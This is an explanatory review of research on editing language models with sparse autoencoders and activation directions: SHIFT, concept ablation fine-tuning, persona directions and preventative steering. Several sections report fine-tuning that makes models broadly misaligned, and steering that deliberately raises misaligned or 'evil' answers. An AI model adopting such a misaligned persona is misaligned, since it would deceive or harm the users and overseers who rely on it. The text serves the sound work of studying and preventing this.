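Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, then judges the features in place of a human. For each feature, it reads five passages of web text on which the feature is most active and five tokens that the feature makes more likely, then rates the feature's relation to each concept from 0 to 4. The model often gave 0 to related features, so any rating of 1 or more counts as related. Karvonen and colleagues labelled 60 examples by hand and revised the prompt after looking at disagreements. Cohen's kappa between the model's and the humans' judgments was then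 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. These figures indicate moderate agreement, and they may be too high if they come from the same 60 examples used to revise the prompt.

The Amazon task uses pairs of product types, such as books versus CDs and vinyl, or pet supplies versus office products. Pythia-70M recognized product types too poorly for this task, so only Gemma-2-2B was tested on it.

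Because probes on Gemma relied mostly on profession, Karvonen and colleagues also reversed the biography test, treating profession as the unwanted cue and gender as the label to recover. The table shows accuracy on the label to recover, using the best SAE in each case.

| Model | Professions | Concept removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | Professor, nurse | Gender | 72% | 91% |
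| Pythia-70M | Architect, journalist | Gender | 63% | 88% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Professor, nurse | Profession | 64% | 83% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Architect, journalist | Profession | 69% | 94% |

The Gemma rows are mild evidence that ablation can remove the influence of more than a handful of words, since a biography reveals a profession through many different words. The evidence is only mild because nobody tested word deletion for comparison, and the probe could still detect gender from the pronouns.

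SHIFT needs texts with two labels that a researcher can make coincide. Karvonen and colleagues added a second test, targeted probe perturbation, that needs only one label with several classes. They train a probe for each class, ablate the features that matter most to one probe, and check whether that probe loses accuracy while the others do not. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) still uses both tests, and computes the targeted probe perturbation score as the average accuracy lost by the targeted probes minus the average lost by the rest. An SAE that uses the same features for related classes, such as similar professions, will score poorly.

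### What the judge contributes

Karvonen and colleagues also built a version without the judge. It trains a second probe to predict the spurious label and ablates the features with the largest effects on that probe. Across SAEs, scores before and after applying the judge correlated at 0.81 for SHIFT and 0.88 for targeted removal. They concluded that the faster version without the judge is a good proxy for the one with the judge.

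The correlation of 0.81 shows that the two versions mostly agree on which SAEs are better, which isn't enough to conclude that nobody needs to interpret the features. Each score also leaves about a third of the variation in the other unexplained, and some of that may come from the judge's mistakes.

The version without the judge also uses information that SHIFT was designed to do without, because training a probe on gender alone requires labelled biographies in which gender and profession vary separately. Karvonen and colleagues equate this method with the feature skyline, the benchmark for which Marks and colleagues chose features using balanced labels. So the result suggests that labels for the cue can replace interpretation. Such labels might be fairly easy to get for gender, because one could in principle train the second probe on biographies from other professions, without any male nurses.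 Interpretation would then matter mainly when nobody knows what the cue is.

The judge also guards against rewarding SAEs for features that people can't interpret. Without it, a standard SAE with random weights did relatively well on Gemma. About 9,000 of its features were active at once in a space of 2,304 dimensions, and Karvonen and colleagues think this density explains its score. Ablating such features can change a probe's answers even though people can't interpret them.

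Muhamed, Diab and Smith also used labels in place of judgment in *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024). They thought that ordinary SAEs might lack features for rare concepts, so they used five biographies to retrieve 8 million tokens of similar text and trained the SAEs further on it. These specialized SAEs raised SHIFT's worst-group accuracy on Pythia-70M from 76.0% to 88.5%. After the classifier was retrained, their advantage shrank to 0.5 percentage points (89.5% against 89.0%).

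Muhamed and colleagues chose which features to ablate by their effect on gender predictions over the balanced set, and how many to ablate by profession accuracy on a development set. Their figures for ordinary SAEs are identical to those Marks and colleagues got with human judgment, so the 12.5-point gain may come partly from using labels to select features. A better-controlled comparison used SAEs an eighth as wide. With ordinary SAEs of that size, SHIFT reached 57.1% on the worst group even after retraining, compared with 88.5% with specialized ones. Although retraining can correct for an imprecise ablation, it can't make up for features the SAE never learned.

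### What SAEBench kept, and a later audit

*SAEBench* included both scores in a set of eight and applied the set to more than 200 SAEs of seven types. It dropped the judge and ablated the features most associated with the spurious label, reporting results mainly for 20 features at a time. Simple baselines beat SAEs on several of its tasks, but it kept those tasks to cover many aspects of SAE quality.

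On Gemma-2-2B, Matryoshka SAEs, which learn concepts at several levels of generality, were best at removing spurious cues. Among most other types, larger SAEs did worse than smaller ones. A likely reason is that a larger SAE splits one concept into many narrow features, so ablating a fixed number of features removes less of the concept. However, the pattern persisted when the researchers varied that number. Matryoshka SAEs did not show the same advantage on the smaller Pythia-160M.

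These rankings now look doubtful. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, tested whether the scores reliably measure quality. With ten features ablated, five runs of the spurious-cue score on one SAE averaged 0.174. Two SAEs with one run each would have to differ by about 0.031 for the difference to be meaningful. More seriously, with ten features ablated, the score fell during training for two of four SAEs. Karvonen and colleagues had found that scores rose with training on average, so the result evidently depends on the choice of SAEs and settings.

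Chanin also tested both scores on artificial activations built by adding up known directions, as in *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), so one can check how well an SAE recovers them. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on such data and compared them with a perfect SAE that uses the true directions. The spurious-cue score placed the perfect SAE below 11 of the trained ones. Its rank correlation with true quality was +0.65 when ablating ten features, but −0.31 at 50 and −0.64 at 500. With ten features ablated, the targeted-removal score had almost no correlation with how closely the learned directions matched the true ones. Chanin recommends against using either score.

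A high score on either test is therefore a poor reason to trust an SAE for editing. This does not invalidate the original SHIFT result, which is based on the corrected classifier's accuracy.

### Whether features recur in another SAE

Training an SAE starts from random weights, which are set by a number called the seed. If a feature is part of the model, an SAE trained from another seed should contain an equivalent one. Chanin cites a finding by Paulo and Belrose that only about 30% of features recur when one trains the same SAE again. Researchers usually compare features by checking whether they point in the same direction. For editing, it is more useful to check whether removing them has the same effect.

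Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this on DINOv2 and SigLIP, two networks that turn images into vectors. In each of three settings, Li trained five SAEs and matched 128 features from each with their closest counterparts in the other four, giving 2,560 pairs. Li then ablated each feature and its match separately. If $\delta$ is the change in the network's output from the first ablation and $\delta'$ the change from the second, the error is

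$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \lVert \delta' - \delta \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert \delta \rVert^2},$$

with the sums running over a set of test images. A pair passes if the error is at most 0.25. A match whose effect points the same way but is half as large would just pass.

At layer 6 of DINOv2, 12% of pairs passed, compared with 41% at layer 11 of SigLIP and 70% at layer 11 of DINOv2 with an SAE half as wide. None passed when Li shuffled the matches or used SAEs with random directions, so the successes were not due to chance. At layer 6 of DINOv2, 208 of 512 pairs failed even though the two features wrote fairly similar directions and responded to fairly similar directions (cosine above 0.7). Two features can add the same direction to the activations and still be active on different parts of an image.

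Li also tested whether a missing feature was present but split into several, by fitting a weighted combination of all the second SAE's features. This raised the number of passing pairs in the third setting only from 1,790 to 1,852.

These percentages come from image models and shouldn't be applied to language models. SHIFT's task is also easier than reproducing single features, because it ablates dozens at once and only their combined effect has to remove the cue. Two SAEs could therefore give equally good corrections through different features. Still, finding a "gender feature" in one SAE is weak evidence that it is a fixed part of the model, and a developer would do well to repeat the correction with a second SAE.

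### Scores for choosing features

Many researchers find features by their activity. For example, they might rank features by how strongly their activity correlates with some behaviour, then ablate or steer with the top few. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, argue that such rankings don't necessarily predict what the edit will do. A feature can accompany a behaviour without affecting it. An edit may also produce activations that never occur on ordinary text, so observing the model on ordinary text doesn't show how it will respond to them.

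Their alternative is the first-order effect of the planned edit. If the edit changes the activations $H$ by $\Delta(H)$, and $F$ is the output of interest, this effect is

$$\alpha = \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(H) \cdot \nabla F(H)\big].$$

It needs one backward pass per prompt and is closely related to the attribution patching that Marks and colleagues used to shortlist features.

Guo and colleagues compared the two approaches on four language models, from GPT-2 to Llama-3.1-8B. When ablating a single feature had some effect, gradients predicted the direction of that effect correctly in 91–97% of cases, compared with 17–35% for a linear probe on feature activity. The probe did worse than chance partly because they counted a prediction of zero as wrong. It read only the last token of the prompt, so it often predicted no effect for features active earlier. On new prompts, ablating sets of features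 chosen by gradient also had larger effects than ablating sets chosen by correlation or probe weights. This is less surprising, since the gradient estimates the effect of ablation, but it shows that the estimate also holds on prompts that weren't used to make it. The estimate becomes unreliable for very large edits.

This evidence favours SHIFT's first step, which already ranks features by their estimated effect. Wang and colleagues shortlisted features in GPT-4o by how much their activity rose, then steered with each one to see what it did. The warning applies to anyone who selects features without checking their effects.

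### SAE steering against simple baselines

The best-known negative result about editing with SAEs concerns steering. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested many ways of getting two Gemma-2 models to work a given concept into their answers. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for use of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three,

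$$\frac{3}{1/c + 1/r + 1/f},$$

which is zero if any rating is zero. An answer that mentions baseball in every sentence but ignores the question therefore gets nothing. Prompting worked best, followed by fine-tuning. SAEs did worse even than a difference in means computed from labelled examples.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that SAE steering scored poorly in *AxBench* largely because of bad labels. Wu and colleagues took their concepts from automatic descriptions of SAE features. If a description is wrong, steering with the feature produces something other than the described concept, and the SAE scores badly. Jørgensen and Hansen instead matched features to the tags that users put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball". They filtered out rare tags and features that seemed to have little effect on the output, then kept the 50 best matches from each forum. They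 also tuned the steering strength separately for each feature. On several forums, SAE steering then scored about as well as the LoRA fine-tuning in *AxBench*, though still below prompting.

Jørgensen and Hansen claim in their subtitle that SAEs "*can* outperform simple baselines", but their evidence is weaker than that suggests. The LoRA score comes from the original benchmark, which used different concepts. Prompting also scored higher with the new tags, and they suggest that simpler labels may have helped. They argue that this can't be the full explanation, because SAE steering nearly caught up with prompting on the rating for using the concept. That makes a good case that the original test underrated SAE features. But they kept only the concepts that their SAEs represented best, and did not rerun LoRA or difference in means on them. The tagged posts used to identify a good SAE feature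 could also serve as labelled examples for difference in means, so a comparison with that method is still needed.

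## Concept ablation fine-tuning: removing directions while the model trains

SHIFT changes how the language model runs without changing its weights. Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, applies a similar ablation while the language model is training. The developer picks directions that represent unwanted concepts and projects them out of the activations at every training step, so the model must learn to fit the data without using them. Later papers mostly cite CAFT for greatly reducing emergent misalignment in models fine-tuned on insecure code.

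### Choosing and removing the directions

*Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) describes getting the directions from either an SAE or principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Nadaf adds that finding the directions requires comparing the original model with a copy that fine-tuning has already made misaligned. A developer therefore fine-tunes once to produce the misalignment, looks for the directions involved, and fine-tunes again with some of them ablated.

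A person has to decide which directions to ablate, and the choice matters a great deal. According to Nadaf, ablating the leading principal components without interpreting them removed the misalignment but also destroyed the intended task. *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026) supports this with a related method that blocks SAE features while fine-tuning ClinicalBERT, a language model for medical text. Blocking features that reflected artifacts in the data improved the model's predictions, while blocking an equal number of features related to mortality made them worse. The mortality features are a more demanding control than a random direction because, like the artifact features, they have a recognizable meaning.

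Let the columns of $Q$ be perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the chosen directions. At the chosen layers, every forward pass during training replaces the activation $h$ with

$$h' = h - QQ^{\top}h.$$

With a single direction, this is the projection $h - (h \cdot v)\,v$. Drake and Eberstadt note that CAFT is evaluated without the ablation. The finished model therefore runs normally, and any improvement has to come from changes to its weights during training. SHIFT, by contrast, needs its ablation whenever the classifier runs.

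### Why training finds another solution

Because the ablation is part of the forward pass, it also changes the gradients that determine how the weights move. By the chain rule, the loss $L$ satisfies

$$\nabla_h L = (I - QQ^{\top})\,\nabla_{h'} L,$$

so the same projection removes the part of the gradient that lies along the ablated directions. Take $v = (0.6, 0.8)$ and suppose the gradient at $h'$ is $(1, 2)$, which has a component of 2.2 along $v$. The gradient that reaches the earlier layers is $(1, 2) - 2.2 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (-0.32, 0.24)$, which has none.

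The gradient through $h$ therefore doesn't push the earlier layers to write more of the concept. The next layer can't learn to use the concept either, since that component of its input is always zero. Training still lowers the loss using the rest of the gradient, and it can find the narrow rule if the model can represent it in the remaining directions. Unlike a penalty, the projection has no strength to tune, and it doesn't let training keep a little of the unwanted concept to get a better fit.

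Ablating $v$ during training does not guarantee success. Training can still make the weights write along $v$ as a side effect of other changes, which would affect the model once the ablation is removed. The model might also represent the same concept along other directions, or at layers that the ablation doesn't touch.

Another difficulty is that a concept can have legitimate uses. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) therefore proposes modifying the weight gradients instead of the activations. The method finds the direction from the LoRA update, without labels, and aims to stop fine-tuning from learning the spurious correlation while leaving the concept available. With the biographies, the model would ideally still represent gender but not learn to predict professions from it.

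### Results on insecure code

Drake and Eberstadt report that CAFT reduced emergent misalignment from insecure code roughly tenfold on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, using PCA directions, and about sixfold on Mistral-Small-24B. Nadaf cautions that the often-quoted "order of magnitude" is a round figure, and that results varied severalfold depending on the model and on whether the directions came from PCA or an SAE. Betley and colleagues measured a misaligned answer rate of 4.7% on the same Qwen model. If CAFT started from a similar rate, a tenfold reduction would lower it by about four percentage points.

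Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, credit CAFT with a better trade-off on these two models but list several drawbacks. It needs access to the weights, and someone has to interpret features again for each model. Nobody had tested it across the range of models in their study, which spans four families and 4 to 671 billion parameters. They also list having to train an SAE for each model, although the tenfold result used PCA and so didn't need one.

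A much simpler remedy for this fault is to add 100 benign examples to the training data. Nadaf notes that Casademunt and colleagues themselves reported that this works as well. CAFT is therefore useful mainly where a developer can't change the data, which is the same condition Samuel Marks set for interpretability in general.

### The misaligned persona as a shortcut

Drake and Eberstadt studied when fine-tuning makes a model broadly misaligned. They trained the general-purpose Qwen2.5-32B on the 6,000 insecure-code examples of Betley and colleagues, using either LoRA or full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights. They then asked each model eight questions unrelated to code, usually collecting 800 answers, and counted those that a judge model found both coherent and misaligned. The rate was 3.4% with LoRA at rank 32 and 0.3% with full fine-tuning, which was no more than they would expect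 from training on secure code.

The rank of a LoRA update is the number of independent directions in which it can change each weight matrix. In a separate series of runs, the share of misaligned answers fell from 10.4% at rank 1 to 7.4% at rank 8, 5.1% at rank 32 and 1.3% at rank 64. Smaller Qwen2.5 models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, stayed at or below about 2% at every rank.

Drake and Eberstadt computed a "persona direction" in the 32-billion-parameter model by subtracting its mean activation on aligned answers from its mean activation on misaligned answers. They then measured the cosine between this direction and the average change that fine-tuning made to the activations. The cosine was +0.17 for LoRA at rank 1, +0.05 at rank 64 and −0.10 for full fine-tuning, so full fine-tuning moved the model slightly away from the persona. Full fine-tuning on secure code had much the same effect,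 so this movement was not a response to the insecure examples.

They explain the pattern by treating the persona as a shortcut for reducing the training loss. The original model already represents a misaligned persona that is somewhat able to produce insecure code. A low-rank update has little capacity to build a separate mechanism for insecure code, so strengthening the persona is easier. Full fine-tuning has enough capacity to build the separate mechanism. The full fine-tuning checkpoints fit this account, since insecure code appeared early in training while misaligned answers never exceeded 0.75%.

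As a more direct test, they steered the original model slightly along the persona direction and measured the slope of the training loss. The slope was −0.52 on insecure code, meaning that more of the persona lowered the loss, and about zero for a random direction. By the end of full fine-tuning it had shrunk to −0.004, as expected if the model no longer benefited from the persona. However, the original model's slope on secure code was −0.37, so most of the persona's effect on the loss seems to have little to do with the code being insecure.

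Bad medical advice produced about 22% misaligned answers even with full fine-tuning. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that some tasks are so close to general misalignment that learning them leads directly to it, however much capacity the model has. Explicit harm can't be the whole reason, because advice on extreme sports was more explicitly harmful but produced only 6.4%. The size of the loss slope after full fine-tuning correctly ranked the misalignment rates of four datasets, but with so few, a perfect ranking would occur by chance one time in 24. The slopes can also be computed only after the model has been trained.

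The idea of closeness is hard to test. Drake and Eberstadt's geometric measure of it barely distinguished medical advice from code, and they ask readers to treat closeness as an intuition. Wang and colleagues did get misalignment when they fully fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code. Drake and Eberstadt suppose that insecure code lies closer to general misalignment in GPT-4o than in Qwen, but they had no way to measure this. Gemma-2-27B learned to write insecure code with little sign of broad misalignment (1.7%, against 0.5% for its control), so the results may not carry over to other model families.

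Two further experiments suggest that the persona direction affects behaviour. Adding it to a model that shared only pretraining with the source model produced 2.8% misaligned answers, compared with about 1.1% for random directions. Projecting it out of a model trained on bad medical advice reduced misaligned answers from 21.4% to 9.8%, while projecting out a random direction left the rate near 22%. This ablation was done after training, so it doesn't show what ablation during training would have done.

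### Training without the persona direction

Drake and Eberstadt then repeated the rank-32 LoRA training on insecure code while projecting the persona direction out of a band of late layers. They removed the projection before testing, as in CAFT. Unlike CAFT, their method used one direction computed from the model's own answers, so nobody had to interpret a list of components.

Concept ablation fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 4.75% to 1.6%, compared with 4.4% for a random-direction control. Inoculation prompting, a simpler method, reduced them to 0.0% by describing the insecure code as a requested security exercise.

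With 800 answers per model, 1.6% and 4.4% are about 13 and 35 misaligned answers. A gap that large is unlikely to come from sampling answers alone, but each condition had only one training run, and runs can differ a lot. In the transplant experiment, one seed produced a single misaligned answer among 251 coherent prose answers, even with no intervention to prevent misalignment.

The effect on in-domain performance is also uncertain. The model trained without the persona direction wrote insecure code in 8.0% of its coherent code answers, close to the 10.4% of the random-direction control, and Drake and Eberstadt conclude that it kept the narrow skill. But in the inoculation comparison, the ordinary LoRA model scored 27.8%. If the two evaluations are comparable, projecting out either direction kept the model from learning much of this skill. Inoculation prompting had a similar effect, lowering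 the figure to 9.7%.

### When steering away makes things worse

One of Drake and Eberstadt's experiments had the opposite result. They fully fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on bad medical advice while steering it away from the persona direction, and the share of misaligned answers rose from 24.2% to 49.7%, averaged over three training seeds. Random directions of the same size gave 15.5% to 19.4%, so the increase was specific to the persona direction.

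Their explanation is that training compensates for the steering. Suppose the data favour a persona component of $c$, and the steering subtracts $a$ from every activation. The weights then have to produce $c + a$ to leave $c$ after the subtraction. Once the steering stops, the model has more of the persona than ordinary training would have given it. Preventative steering uses the same effect in reverse, by adding the unwanted direction during training.

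Drake and Eberstadt conclude that removing a direction can backfire when the training data are openly harmful. Nadaf replies that projection differs from steering because it sets the component of $h$ along $v$ to zero whatever the weights produce, so the weights have nothing to compensate for. The algebra supports this, since a change in $h$ along $v$ still changes the loss after steering but has no effect through that layer after projection.

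The first three experiments in the table come from Drake and Eberstadt and the last two from Nadaf. The two studies used different questions and judges, so rates can be compared only within a row.

| Model and training | Intervention | Misaligned without it | Misaligned with it | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32B, LoRA, insecure code | Projection during training | 4.75% | 1.6% | 4.4% |
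| 32B, full, medical advice | Projection after training | 21.4% | 9.8% | about 22% |
| 7B, full, medical advice | Steering away during training | 24.2% | 49.7% | 15.5–19.4% |
| 14B, LoRA, financial advice | Projection during training | 27.7% | 0.0% | 27.5% |
| 14B, LoRA, published misaligned model | Projection after training | 27.9% | 17.7% | 28.2% |

Nadaf's reply relies partly on the second row, which it treats as an ablation during training with the same data and method as the steering experiment. That ablation was actually done after training, so it can't settle the matter. The fourth row is better evidence, because the financial advice was openly harmful and projection during training still prevented misalignment. But that experiment used LoRA on a different model. Neither study tested projecting out the persona during full fine-tuning on bad medical advice, which would decide between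 them.

### What the persona subspace carries

Nadaf projected out up to four directions at each of three layers. The directions were chosen before any fine-tuning, which avoids CAFT's first step of training a misaligned model. They came from four domains (medicine, finance, sport and code), and the subspaces for different domains overlapped about 657 times as much as random ones would. Adding the leading direction to the original model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned without any fine-tuning, while a random vector of equal size produced no misaligned answers over the same range.

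Several checks support the result. The misalignment rate stayed at 0.024% after a second pass through the training data, which might have given the model time to find another route to misalignment, compared with 25.3% without the projection. The projection also worked just as well after Nadaf removed the persona directions' overlap with a direction for behaving as an assistant. The random control is weaker evidence because random directions carry much less of the model's normal activity than the persona directions do, and Nadaf did not test directions matched for this.

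The main problem is that the model lost the narrow behaviour. Before the experiment, Nadaf required the model's score on its narrow task to change by no more than 5 percentage points, but it fell from 90.2% to zero. This is partly because the narrow task was to give reckless financial advice, and the same alignment score measured both that and broad misalignment, so a model that became well-behaved everywhere had to fail the narrow task. Nadaf did not test general capability, and can't rule out that the projection removed the model's ability to represent any kind of character.

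The contrast with insecure code makes sense if giving reckless advice is itself part of the persona. A model can write insecure code without being malicious in general, but it may not be able to give reckless advice without some of the concept that the projection removes. Ablation can separate two rules only if the model can follow the intended one without the ablated concept.

Nadaf also tried projecting the same directions out of the weight gradients instead of the activations. This had no effect, with 26.6% misaligned answers against 26.7% without it. Apparently the weights can increase the persona's influence without moving along the persona directions. Other methods that edit gradients may fail for the same reason, although *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* takes its direction from the weight update, so this result doesn't test that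 method directly.

### A test on the traces of fine-tuning

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) tried CAFT on a different problem. They compared models before and after narrow fine-tuning by averaging the difference in activations over the first five tokens of unrelated web text. Adding this difference back to the fine-tuned model made it write text resembling its training data. An AI agent with access to such results identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of 33 models. An agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39%, even with ten times as many interactions.

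They think the traces are a form of overfitting. If every training document is about baking cakes, a model can lower its loss by representing cakes all the time. To check this, they replaced the fine-tuned model's activation along the difference vector with the original model's. Loss on the fine-tuning data rose in all three models tested, and loss on ordinary text fell in two of them.

CAFT reduced these traces only modestly. Poor implementation is unlikely to be the reason, since Helena Casademunt, the first author of the CAFT paper, helped with the test. The model may have encoded the constant topic along other directions when the ablation blocked the first ones.

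The aim here differs from preventing emergent misalignment because the trace reflects the subject the model is supposed to learn, and success depends on whether someone can still read that subject from its activations. A model could pass a behavioural test while keeping a readable trace, so this result provides little evidence about whether CAFT prevents unwanted behaviour. It does suggest that ablating a few directions may not remove all the information associated with them.

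Mixing in unrelated text worked better. Even one ordinary document for every ten fine-tuning documents weakened the traces considerably, and with two ordinary documents for each fine-tuning document, the steering results came close to those of an unaffected model. But the mixing also made models learn the intended false facts less well, especially Llama 3.2 1B.

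## Preventative steering: adding the unwanted trait during training

While CAFT blocks an unwanted concept during training, preventative steering supplies it from outside, so that training pushes the weights less toward producing it. Chen and colleagues introduced the method in 2025 together with persona vectors, which are directions for character traits such as evil, sycophancy and hallucination. Kaczér and colleagues compared it with several simpler remedies for emergent misalignment. Steering prevented broad misalignment about as well as anything they tried, but it often stopped the model from learning the narrow task, and carefully chosen training data had fewer drawbacks.

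### Computing and adding a persona vector

To get an "evil" vector, Kaczér and colleagues ask the original model the same questions under two system prompts (standing instructions placed before a conversation). One prompt tells it to be evil and the other to be helpful. A judge model reads the answers, and they keep only the questions where the first prompt produced an evil answer and the second a good one. For question $q_i$, let $h_+^l(q_i)$ be the activation at layer $l$ averaged over the tokens of the evil answer, and $h_-^l(q_i)$ the same for the helpful answer. The vector is the difference in means over $N$ questions:

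$$e^l = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h_+^l(q_i) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h_-^l(q_i).$$

At every step of fine-tuning, they add a fixed multiple of it to the model's activations at that layer:

$$\tilde h^l = h^l + \alpha\, e^l.$$

The steering used $\alpha = 5$, which adds five times the average difference between evil and helpful answers. The vector stays the same throughout training, and the developer removes it at deployment.

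Computing the vector took less than one GPU-hour and, unlike CAFT, needs no misaligned copy of the model. But the developer has to name the unwanted trait in advance.

### Why adding a trait can prevent it

Suppose that a single number describes how strongly the model shows the trait, and that fitting the training data best takes 3 units. Let the weights contribute $w$ and the steering $a$. A simple loss with these properties is

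$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(w + a - 3)^2, \qquad \frac{dL}{dw} = w + a - 3.$$

Without steering, the slope at $w = 0$ is −3, so gradient descent raises $w$ until it reaches 3, and the finished model has the trait in full. If steering supplies 3 units, the slope is zero from the start, so the weights learn none of the trait and the model has none when the steering is removed. If steering supplies 5, the weights settle at −2, and the finished model has less of the trait than it began with. Steering away from the trait makes the weights learn more of it, which is how Drake and Eberstadt explain the extra misalignment in their experiment.

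In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) measured the corresponding slope in a real model. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 4,681 openly evil answers and computed the cosine between the evil vector and the direction in which gradient descent would move the activations. A positive cosine means training pushes the model towards the trait. The cosine was +0.012 without steering and −0.021 with twice the evil vector added, so steering reversed the push. A random vector of the same size did not. After training, the steered model's activations pointed less along the evil vector than the original model's did, as in the example where steering supplies 5 units.

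However, the example does not predict how much steering is enough. The training loss was lowest with 0.75 times the vector, which corresponds to the 3 units in the example, but the model still became quite evil at around that strength. On a scale from 0 to 100, its evil score was 92 without steering, 63 at strength 1, 33 at strength 2, and 3 at strength 9. One possible reason for the mismatch is that the weights can also produce evil answers through other directions or layers, which the example leaves out by using a single number.

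Editing the gradients directly gave similar results. When Grant and colleagues trained without steering but removed the gradient's component along the evil vector at every layer, the score hardly changed (89.6, against 90.0). Nadaf got a similar null result from projecting persona directions out of the weight gradients. When Grant and colleagues instead forced this component to point away from evil, the score fell to 0.5, but doing this for more than one pass through the data made the model incoherent. Removing the component from a steered run raised the score from 23.6 to 43.2, so steering must also protect the model in some other way.

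Preventative steering is only partly specific to the targeted trait. Replacing the evil vector with a sycophancy vector of the same size left 95% of the evil expression in place, and a random vector left 98%. But when every evil training answer was in capital letters, steering with the evil vector at strength 2 also cut the model's use of capitals from 99% to 51%. Strengths that almost completely prevented the evil trait also stopped the model from learning to write in capitals. The method also works less well for some traits, lowering the hallucination score on the same model only from 99.3 to 86.0.

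### The datasets and the criteria

Kaczér and colleagues consider a company that lets customers fine-tune its models and wants to prevent emergent misalignment without making the service less useful. They say a remedy should prevent broad misalignment, let the model learn both the narrow task and benign tasks, and keep its answers coherent.

They used four harmful datasets with 6,000 examples each. One is the insecure code of Betley and colleagues. The others contain subtly harmful legal, medical and security advice, which Chua and colleagues generated with Claude Sonnet 3.7. For each dataset, they used LoRA to train Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters.

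Broad misalignment was measured with eight general questions, each asked in three formats. GPT-4o-mini scored the answers from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, and as incoherent if it scores below 50 for coherence. The same judge measured in-domain performance on 30 held-out questions per dataset, where a high rate of misaligned answers counts as a success.

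### The rival methods

The KL penalty compares the fine-tuned model's output probabilities with the original model's on the harmful training data. With LoRA, this takes only an extra forward pass with the adapter switched off. The penalty directly opposes learning the narrow task, because bad medical advice is where the original model's probabilities differ most from those the model is being trained to produce.

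A penalty on distance in feature space applies the same idea to activations:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\lVert x_\theta - x_{\theta_0} \rVert^2,$$

where $x_\theta$ strings together the new model's residual-stream activations from every fifth layer and $x_{\theta_0}$ the original's. For inoculation prompting, they replaced the usual system prompt with "You are an evil, malicious assistant" during training.

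The remaining methods, which Kaczér and colleagues call interleaving, mix ordinary instruction-following examples into the harmful data. The simplest version draws these examples at random from the benign part of WildGuardMix, a public dataset. An "on-policy" version uses the same kind of prompts, but the original model writes the answers.

Interleaving++ instead selects the examples that a misaligned model finds much less likely than an aligned one does. For a question $q$ with an answer $a$ of $T$ tokens, the loss of model $\theta$ is

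$$\ell_\theta = -\frac{\log p_\theta(a_1 \mid q) + \log p_\theta(a_2 \mid q, a_1) + \dots + \log p_\theta(a_T \mid q, a_1, \dots, a_{T-1})}{T}.$$

The exponential of this loss is the perplexity, a standard measure of how unexpected a text is to a model. Let $A$ be the aligned model's loss on an example and $M$ the average loss of several models that the developer has deliberately made misaligned. The score of the example is then

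$$s = \frac{M - A}{A + \varepsilon}.$$

If the aligned model's loss is 1.0 and the misaligned models' losses average 1.5, the score is about 0.5. The small constant $\varepsilon$ prevents enormous scores for short answers with a loss near zero.

A high score means that the model would get worse at the example if it became misaligned, so including the example makes misalignment increase the training loss. Many of the top-scoring examples were refusals, and training on those made answers to general questions less coherent. Interleaving++ therefore drops any answer with a word such as "sorry" or "cannot" among its first ten words. The version without this filter is called Interleaving+.

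### Results on the harmful datasets

The table shows Kaczér and colleagues' results, averaged over the four datasets. "Broad" is the percentage of misaligned answers to general questions, "narrow" is the percentage of misaligned answers on the task itself, and "incoherent" is the percentage of incoherent answers to general questions. All the interleaving rows use 5% extra data.

| Method | Broad, 7B (lower is better) | Narrow, 7B (higher is better) | Incoherent, 7B | Broad, 32B | Narrow, 32B | Incoherent, 32B |
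|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 18.8 | 35.7 | 18.1 | 30.3 | 44.4 | 7.7 |
| KL penalty | 1.6 | 19.2 | 1.3 | 2.8 | 18.7 | 0.0 |
| Feature distance | 18.8 | 36.0 | 17.8 | – | – | – |
| Preventative steering | 0.8 | 22.8 | 4.1 | 0.6 | 13.1 | 0.2 |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5 | 34.6 | 14.0 | 4.5 | 31.7 | 6.1 |
| Random interleaving | 2.2 | 35.5 | 18.5 | 5.2 | 41.2 | 7.4 |
| On-policy interleaving | 2.4 | 37.2 | 12.9 | 5.1 | 42.9 | 1.8 |
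| Interleaving++ | 1.0 | 36.3 | 13.4 | 4.5 | 40.7 | 7.7 |

Each score comes from a single training run, so small differences mean little. On the 7B model, steering and Interleaving++ prevented broad misalignment about equally well, but only Interleaving++ preserved performance on the narrow task. On the 32B model, steering was clearly better at preventing broad misalignment, but it also reduced performance on the narrow task more.

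The penalty on feature distance had almost no effect, and raising $\lambda$ from 0.01 to 1.0 barely changed the results. The penalty may have been too weak throughout, so this is a poor test of the method.

### Why steering weakens the narrow task

The effect of steering differed greatly between code and advice, which the averages don't show. On the 7B model, steering barely changed the narrow rate for insecure code, which was 51.3% with steering and 51.6% without a defence. For legal advice, steering reduced the narrow rate from 22.7% to 3.9% on the 7B model and from 31.3% to 0.9% on the 32B model.

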